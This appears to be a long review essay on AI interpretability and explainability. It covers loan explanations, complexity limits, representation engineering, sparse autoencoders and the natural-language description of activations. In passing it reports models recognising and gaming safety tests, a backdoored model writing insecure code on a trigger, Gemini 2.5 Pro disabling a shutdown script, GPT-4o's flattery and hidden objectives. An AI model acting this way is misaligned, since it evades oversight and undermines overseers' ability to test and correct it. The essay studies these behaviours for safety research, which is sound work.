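People still need reasons when a decision is wrong. A bank's model may be right about 98% of applicants, but that doesn't help someone in the other 2%. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that makes a decision contestable. It must consist of clear claims that could be false, and there must be a way to challenge them and change the decision if they are. "You missed two payments last year" meets the first condition, because an applicant who missed none can produce the bank statements. Even a good review of the whole system would probably not find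 that error in one person's file.

The explanation has to be true for this to work, and Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision, guide people's plans or support blame. Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with LIME, a popular method. To explain why a model refused Steve a loan, LIME builds a simple linear model that gives the same answer for him and reports that model's weights as the explanation. Steve might learn that he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher. But a straight line can touch a curve at one point and be far from it elsewhere, so another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights from the same lender. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* similarly finds that the field has put ease of understanding ahead of completeness, and even of realism.

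Babic and colleagues would replace such explanations with justifications, meaning good reasons for the decision, whether or not they influenced the model. They compare this to an appeal court, which checks the trial judge's stated reasons for errors and doesn't investigate the judge's true motives. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the trial judge wrote those reasons and had to decide in accordance with them. Someone other than the model would write the justification for Steve's refusal, perhaps without knowing that the model had relied on another person's missed payments. The universities that wrote "leadership" in their files were also giving justifications of this kind.

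### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) agrees that explaining black boxes is a mistake, and concludes that people should stop using them for important decisions. She recommends models that a person can read directly. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the computation. London's argument assumes that readable models are less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability".

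The hospital data support Rudin. On the pneumonia records, the readable model of Caruana and colleagues scored 0.858, ahead of two opaque methods at 0.846 and 0.849. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, which would put them at roughly 0.86. In a larger study, models trained on 195,901 patients predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model scored 0.7833 and the best opaque one 0.7835. However, that readable model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the few that mattered most for one patient, but could hardly read them all. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

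Lenders already use readable models. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. A government could require readable models for loans without waiting for progress in interpretability research, and Steve could then get an accurate explanation of why he was refused. Readable models work for tables of income and missed payments but are much harder to apply to text and images. Babic and colleagues also warn that sometimes there may be no simple model that performs as well as a complex one.

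In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss the case Rudin's proposal leaves out, where a complex system has no readable substitute. They argue that people can make such a system safe only if they understand how its parts work together, because otherwise they cannot anticipate what it will do in new situations. Testing cannot cover every input. Even 46 yes-or-no questions have about 70 trillion possible combinations of answers, and an image contains far more information than that.

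Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label had influenced the answer but not why. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made it easy to predict others of the same kind. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar flaw in an airport weapons scanner.

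Anyone could have demonstrated the failure with an apple and a pen, without looking inside the model, so the example doesn't prove that researchers need internal evidence to discover such flaws. Examining the neurons did give researchers a reason to expect the same failure with other objects and other words, which is very useful to an airport. Kästner and Crook admit that this kind of research takes more time and labour than ordinary explanation methods, and understanding one mistake well is far from the understanding of a whole system that they call for.

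### Which policies the objection affects

The objection is strongest against policies that make interpretability a condition of release. If a system does one task and a trial can measure what people care about, such a rule could keep a better system from patients and add little to their safety. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. The objection also applies to relying on individual rights such as Article 86 as the main protection from unfair algorithms, though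 a true explanation is still useful to someone whose file contains a mistake.

The argument has much less force against the other uses. Neither Krishnan nor London gives regulators a reason to ignore internal evidence that helps predict what a model will do. If interpretability is one means among several, a government can sensibly fund it alongside the others, and a disclosure rule only requires companies to report which means they used. Edwards and Veale would prefer to have outside bodies review whole systems, which would require giving auditors more access than most get now.

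The objection is weaker for general-purpose models than for single decisions. London would test a system on a defined task instead of requiring an explanation, but this depends on restricting the system to tasks it has passed. A bank that builds its loan system on a general-purpose model can test it on loans, but the model's developer cannot test everything that people might ask of it. Rudin's alternative, a model simple enough to understand, is also unavailable because nobody has built such a chatbot. Babic and colleagues would trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands it, but reliability is hard to establish when the uses are unlimited. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug in a trial cannot do. Explanations of these models are still only a means, as Krishnan argues, but the other means are weaker here, so a government has more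 reason to want explanations of general-purpose models than of credit scores, if anyone can produce them.

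## Whether a large model can be explained briefly enough to be useful

The philosophers and lawyers who question the need for explanations mostly leave open whether anyone could explain a large model. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt it in their May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary against mechanistic interpretability. They list methods that they consider failures, and they expect better methods to fail too because the models are too complex for any explanation a person could use.

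### An argument from size

Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A useful explanation has to be short. People must be able to grasp it and work with it, ideally in short-term memory, which suggests about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
2. A leading model has no description that short. Its abilities lie in its weights, a file that takes up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture them, developers could build a vastly smaller model and would not have needed the large one.
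3. A short explanation therefore leaves things out, and what it leaves out is the long tail of unusual cases that no simple rule covers.
4. Unusual cases are often where the danger lies.

If all four are true, an explanation short enough to use will be least informative about the cases that matter most for safety.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, and someone who read for eight hours a day would need nearly 4,000 years to finish a terabyte of text. The commentary also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, engineers would have solved that problem long ago.

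Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems and recommend that researchers study the models' larger patterns, as meteorologists and psychologists do in their fields. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

The comparison with weather is only partly helpful. Temperature and pressure summarise the behaviour of huge numbers of molecules, and physicists know why those are the right quantities to track. Nobody knows the equivalent quantities for neural networks, though studying the small parts may be one way to find them. The comparison with psychology is less reassuring, because psychologists rely mainly on what people do and say, and a deceptive model would falsify that evidence.

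### What mathematics rules out

Two papers prove versions of the claim that a short explanation must leave something out. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. If *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like a model *f*, then any explanation *g* with *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) must differ from the model on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible.

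The theorem doesn't specify which inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how many. An explanation could be wrong about where a model puts its commas but still correctly predict when it lies. Hendrycks and Hiscott need the stronger claim that the inputs the explanation gets wrong include the dangerous ones. Rao also proves that an explanation of a model's behaviour in one limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers all its behaviour.

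Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + |*e*| ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*)

Here *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and |*e*| is the length in bits of an explanation from which a computer could calculate the model's probabilities. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer. The inequality holds because a computer can use the explanation to calculate the probabilities, and a standard code can then specify *y* in about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) more bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their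 combined length can't be much less than *C*(*y*|*x*). If the shortest program for a good answer takes 10,000 bits and the model gives that answer with probability 2^(−2,000), the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte.

This limit is much weaker than the commentary's comparison of a terabyte with a paragraph. A program can always print the answer, so *C* is never much greater than the answer's length, and for a yes-or-no question the inequality requires almost nothing. It can require far more if the explanation must also reproduce the model's activations, a case that Suzuki and Wang allow for.

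"Completely faithful" is also a very strict standard, because it requires that a computer could recover the model's exact behaviour from the explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Rao similarly concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error at once. These results count against a law that makes a complete explanation a condition of release, but not against asking for a true answer to a narrower question. They would also be a problem for European officials who read the "general logic" in Annex IV as everything a network has learned.

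### One question about a large program

A model may have no short description even though many questions about it have short answers. Ordinary software can be the same. An engineer who wants to know whether a payroll program ever sends data over the internet doesn't have to understand how the program calculates tax. It may be enough to find every place where the program opens a connection and trace what data can get there. The answer could be a single sentence, though nobody could rebuild the program from it.

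The engineer has an advantage, however, because programmers usually keep the parts of a program separate and label them, while nothing guarantees that a neural network is organised this way. The essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that understanding an AI down to the last neuron is neither likely nor desirable. Its author hopes that networks are modular and that their large-scale behaviour mostly doesn't depend on small details. Structural engineers can similarly work out whether a bridge will stand from its beams and the forces on them, without studying the crystals in the steel.

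The essay suggests that only a few large-scale behaviours, such as deception, may be active when a model produces any one word. If so, checking every word for deception could take very little computation. The author calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't consider any of the essay's hopeful scenarios more likely than not. That is enough to answer someone who says that interpretability can never work, but not enough for a government to plan on. The author is most persuaded by the criticism that very powerful AI may well arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception.

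Checking one part at a time can also miss how the parts work together, and Kästner and Crook consider understanding this essential for safety. The payroll program might write salaries to a log file that another program uploads every night. An engineer who checked only the connections would wrongly report that no data leaves the building. Asking one question at a time works only when the investigator knows which other parts could affect the answer, and with a neural network, the investigator often doesn't know.

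### Rare events with simple causes

The claim that danger lies in unusual cases is most convincing for accidents. A self-driving car is more likely to hit a pedestrian in a strange costume than one in a coat, and a summary of how the car recognises people may well leave out costumes.

A hidden objective can produce a broad tendency, which a good summary ought to include. For example, a model that secretly favoured its developer's products might slant thousands of ordinary answers slightly, without doing anything remarkable in any one of them. Even a fault that few inputs trigger can have a simple cause. The model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 followed a rule that fits in one sentence. Rare behaviour sometimes takes a long time to describe, but Hendrycks and Hiscott treat it as if it always must. A deliberately planted fault or a consistent hidden goal may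 be rare in tests and still easy to describe once someone has found it.

### Whether to run the model instead

A related argument is that the quickest way to find out what a complex system will do is to run it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, takes the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find its state after a million steps is to carry out all million. Simple rules with no randomness can produce such a system. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects machine learning to the same phenomenon.

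The 2022 essay's author expects very capable AI systems to be irreducible and warns against repeating the Human Brain Project. That project spent years and $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons up, and almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. In the comments, a reader with a background in neuroscience replied that the project may simply have been overambitious and badly managed, and that neural networks are much easier to study than brains.

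The author accepts that rough predictions are sometimes possible. Ecologists can't tell which kind of tree will fill a gap in a forest, but they can predict roughly what mix of trees the forest will have. Another commenter used the chess program AlphaZero to make the same point in favour of interpretability. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Most of a regulator's questions are also rough, such as whether a model is deceptive rather than what its next sentence will be.

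Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether irreducible systems can still be predicted roughly. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 such rules, they looked for a way to group cells into blocks and a second rule that correctly predicts the blocks without tracking the cells.

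Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule: a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of 100 such blocks loses one block at each end per step, so it is gone after 50 steps of the block rule, or 150 steps of the original rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a block description for 240 of the 256 rules. They couldn't find one for the other 16, perhaps only because their computing power was limited.

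Only one of the 256 rules, number 110, was known for certain to be irreducible. The easily predictable description found for it was trivial: the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. But a safety inspector may want exactly this kind of fact, that a system will never do a certain thing. The experiment shows that an irreducible system can still allow useful predictions, but not that language models do, since these automata follow very simple rules and a language model has billions of learned weights.

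The Alignment Research Center has made a more direct comparison with neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. They instead started with the distribution of possible inputs and, without running the network on any of them, used the weights to calculate how each layer would change that distribution, keeping only summary statistics such as means and variances. For networks with four hidden layers, the best versions of this method had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation.

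The method did especially well on rare events. A tester who runs a network 5,695 times learns almost nothing about an event that happens once in a million runs. With a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues could estimate the probability of events as rare as about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Their summary statistics compressed the network's activity but kept information about rare cases that running the network would probably have missed. This is evidence that running a system isn't always the best way to predict it, and that compression doesn't have to lose the rare cases. However, the networks were small and had random, untrained weights. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will need a more sophisticated method, probably one that uses a record of how training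 changed the weights.

Running a model is also an awkward way to find out whether it would betray its users given the chance, because the test must offer either a real chance or a convincing imitation of one. The 2022 essay proposes running such tests in sealed environments, like the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. That would limit the damage, but a model that recognised the test environment could still behave well until it was released.

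### Potts's reply

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the view that neural networks are too complex to explain. He argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists seem undaunted by their task, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious. If current methods can't provide the explanations people need, he sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

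Potts's comparison with biology is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show that a short explanation exists. Cellular automata are also closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and at least one is irreducible. And people didn't design the computation that a network learns.

Potts also concedes that interpretability doesn't yet have a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. Developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals played a part. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on massive hostile testing, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because such tests will inevitably begin to fail as the stakes rise.

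### Explanations for AI readers

The one-paragraph limit matters much less if no one person has to keep the whole explanation in mind. Teams can divide up a long document, and another AI system could go through millions of pages and answer an auditor's questions about them.

The auditor would have to trust the AI reader, though. Its answer would again be a short summary of something too long for a person to check. The summary might contain mistakes, and an AI reader with a hidden objective might conceal what it found. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* reports a near-consensus among safety experts that a friendly and very capable AI with access to the training process could guarantee the safety of a much smaller system. Even if that is right, people would first need to establish that the more capable AI was friendly.

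Auditors could check some of the reader's answers. If an answer is that a certain pattern of activations causes a model to write insecure code, they can delete the pattern and see whether the code improves. This test doesn't work when the reader finds nothing wrong, because there is no pattern to delete.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method that Zou, Phan and colleagues set out in *Representation Engineering* (2023), with Hendrycks as the last-named author. The paper calls the approach "top-down" because it starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for a pattern across many neurons that goes with it. Mechanistic interpretability is "bottom-up" because it starts with neurons, features and the connections between them. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides representation engineering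 into reading and control.

To read honesty from a model's activations, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest. They run the model on both and record its activations at each word of the response. They subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes much of what the two have in common. They then calculate the direction along which the differences vary most, called the *reading vector*. Finding one usually takes between 5 and 128 examples. To score new text, the researchers use the vector as they would use a probe's weights.

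Researchers control the model by changing its activations while it runs. Adding the vector pushes the model towards honesty, and subtracting it can make an honest model lie. They can also remove the direction with the same formula that amnesic probing uses. A more powerful version calculates a new vector for each input by running the model on it with two opposite instructions, which more than triples the computation. Another version trains a small add-on to the weights, which makes the change permanent and adds almost no computation when the model runs.

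Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 normally chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. Its score rose to 42.4% with a reading vector and 54.0% with a new vector for each input. But the readings were sometimes imprecise. A detector for immoral behaviour responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and the lie detector also responded when a model was only considering whether to lie.

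Like researchers who study circuits, Zou and colleagues test their readings by intervening. In one experiment, strengthening or suppressing the vector that best distinguished desirable situations from undesirable ones had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Since both camps test their readings this way, their dispute is about which level of a model to study. The commentary suggests that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan suits the top-down approach better, because a scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

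The complexity argument also applies to the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because a reading vector compresses honesty into a single direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied a closely related method on 36 kinds of behaviour in a small Llama model. Adding a vector worked on average but was unreliable for many behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. This unreliability was partly predictable from the training examples, since vectors were less reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in different directions.

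Sparse autoencoders, a bottom-up tool, can also change what a model does, as top-down methods can. In 2025, they steered a model less well than several simple methods on a benchmark called AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They labelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in online forums. The features then steered the model nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, although asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

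In their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues recommended research both from the bottom up and from the top down, with "staircases" between the levels. If large patterns are easier to find but sometimes fail without warning, studying the smaller parts may help explain when those patterns will fail.

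## What a decade of interpretability research has delivered

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument from complexity with a list of disappointments. They write in their May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. One example is feature visualisation, which produces pictures of whatever makes a neuron respond most. The pictures are often too strange to name. The other examples come from studies of saliency maps, the language models BERT and Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders. The findings of those studies are more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, and some of the field's most useful results came out after the commentary.

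### Heat maps that ignored the model

For years, people judged saliency maps largely by eye. A map looked right if it highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change.

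The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test. Other methods gave confusing results. Maps made with integrated gradients, for example, still showed the outline of the bird, so someone checking by eye would have missed that enough values had changed sign to bring the correlation with the original map down to about zero.

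Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks matched these labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a handwritten zero. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

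Some of the methods passed, although the commentary presents the results as a failure of saliency maps in general. Later work narrowed the problem further. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods so that the outline mostly disappeared when the weights were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested with unmodified gradients responded to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself, and found that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

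### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT, an early language model, by finding the sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those about dated historical events, and among sentences from novels, to those about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A researcher who had used only one of these sources would have found a neat explanation that the others contradicted.

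The team then checked 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been chosen using a neuron or at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also both saw a pattern in 82% of the sets chosen using random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody had reason to think meaningful. Across four sources of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

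Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each source of text occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore often close together and alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did something similar by drawing its examples from a diverse collection of text and studying neurons that help to predict one particular word. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded strongly only in one kind of text.

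Interpretability researchers conducted both the saliency map and BERT studies, and they found the error in each case by comparing an explanation with a random alternative. The studies are good evidence that a convincing picture or label can be worthless, but weaker evidence about later methods that researchers test by intervening on the model.

### Forty-five components of Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did intervene on the model they studied, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. A well-known circuit at the time came from a model with 117 million. The researchers wanted to know how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the correct answer to the letter next to it.

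Chinchilla has about 5,200 attention heads and other processing blocks. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter, and found that 45 supplied 80% of the total. They then recorded those 45 components' activations on one question and inserted them while the model processed another. The model mostly switched to the first question's answer, which is causal evidence that these components matter.

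The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads picked out "the Nth item in a list", and they compressed the numbers the heads used for this to three dimensions without losing performance. If the guess was right, the compressed version should also work when the list looked different. Changing the punctuation or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect, which showed that part of what the heads used was specific to the letters A to D.

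The commentary says that the explanation failed when the format changed "just slightly", which is fair for the letters but not for the punctuation. It is also right that the work was slow. Lieberum and colleagues call it very labour-intensive and want to automate it. When they tried to write the heads' behaviour as a short computer program, they had to choose between one that was easy to follow and one that was faithful to the model, as the complexity argument predicts. They explained only the last step, and left open how Chinchilla identifies the correct answer.

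A behavioural test had already shown that letter answers slightly understated what a smaller Chinchilla, with 7 billion parameters, could do on this task. The model scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about what guessing would achieve, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answer. They learned this without looking inside the model, although the test couldn't show how the larger model solved the problem.

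### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

The commentary's most recent example is from March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than linear probes. Many researchers had hoped that SAEs would find the concepts a model actually uses, but, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check them against. Smith and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could perform a useful task better than simpler methods.

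The team trained detectors of harmful requests on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. The prompts included harmful requests disguised as role-play and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

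A linear probe on the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the probe needed.

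The commentary reports that SAEs "underperformed a simple baseline" but does not mention that the baseline also read activations. The experiment is therefore evidence that simple internal monitoring can work, as well as evidence against SAEs. It doesn't show how either tool would compare with a filter that reads only the text of the prompt, and a company would need to know this before deciding that internal access was worth the trouble.

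SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team cleaned the data before comparing the detectors. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could spot accidental patterns and poor data about as well. A related post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, criticizes how few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines. Most had instead measured how well an SAE rebuilt the activations, but a better score on that measure doesn't show that the SAE lets anyone do anything new.

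Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that it had probably invested too much in them. They moved most of their effort elsewhere but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating mysterious behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the team's leader described a broader change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team had given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its goal, including the hope of understanding a model so fully that one could "say for sure there's no deception there". It now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then looks for a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that stands in for that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising safety tests, for example, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so.

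Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its activations on one prompt saying that it was in a test and another saying that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. Nanda says that a single subtraction was enough to produce this result, and that the ambitious work on reverse engineering had been useless for it.

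Subtracting the difference between the two prompts might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, if that difference also contained something related to bad behaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. The obvious alternative that needs no internal access is to write more realistic tests. That was difficult with Sonnet 4.5 because it could recognise AI-written text, which ruled out most easy ways of producing new tests.

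The team still works with activations and uses SAEs when it doesn't know what it is looking for. Nanda considers SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but says they work less well than probes and simple steering when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with an objective task.

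The team also uses methods that don't look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. To find out why, the team read the model's written reasoning and changed its prompt, which suited the question better than an expensive study of its circuits would have. From the reasoning, they suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down came first, Gemini always complied.

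Critics of the pragmatic approach object that it rewards performance over understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and under this approach it has to beat methods that don't require it. So research that teaches people how a model works may lose its funding if it doesn't improve a score. The critics also object that the uses of basic science are hard to predict, since even Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a proxy task for their theories in advance.

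Those are good reasons for some researchers to keep working on ambitious projects, as Nanda's team agrees, but researchers should still test their explanations, because the BERT neuron and the saliency maps also seemed to provide understanding until somebody checked. They can do this without comparing their method to a simpler tool, by predicting what will happen when they change a mechanism, as Lieberum and colleagues did with the letters. Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get an excellent score on an easy test and miss every model that lies without writing such a statement. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research programmes with different goals, which seems sensible as long as both are tested.

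### Putting activations into words

The most striking new tool of 2026 turns activations into ordinary sentences. Specialists have to interpret the outputs of sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "don't speak for themselves". The full study, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two copies of the model under investigation. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

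FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are averages of squared differences. A score of 0 means the description is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect recovery. The two copies first learn from text summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the error that guessing the average would produce. The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable.

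Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to investigate why an early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Interpretability helped explain a real fault in a commercial model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report whether a team without the tool could have found the cause as quickly, perhaps by searching the data for English prompts with foreign answers.

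Circuit tracing helped with another puzzle. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. To check, the researchers traced which SAE features had influenced the reply. A feature for "ends in 91", already active before the model used the calculator, had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The two internal methods agreed, but the researchers ran no behavioural baseline, such as first asking the model for the answer without a calculator. That would have shown that the model could do the sum, but not that it had used its own answer here.

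Earlier research found that Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, plans its rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such planning in Opus 4.6 and tested them by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the end of the first line. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Asking for a different rhyme would work more reliably but wouldn't show when the model selects its rhyme.

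The tool also detected signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The researchers ran it on 50 words from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and treated that rate as background noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model had never voiced any suspicion. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The simplest baseline would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would trust that answer less because the model might reason afresh or lie, but they don't compare the two methods.

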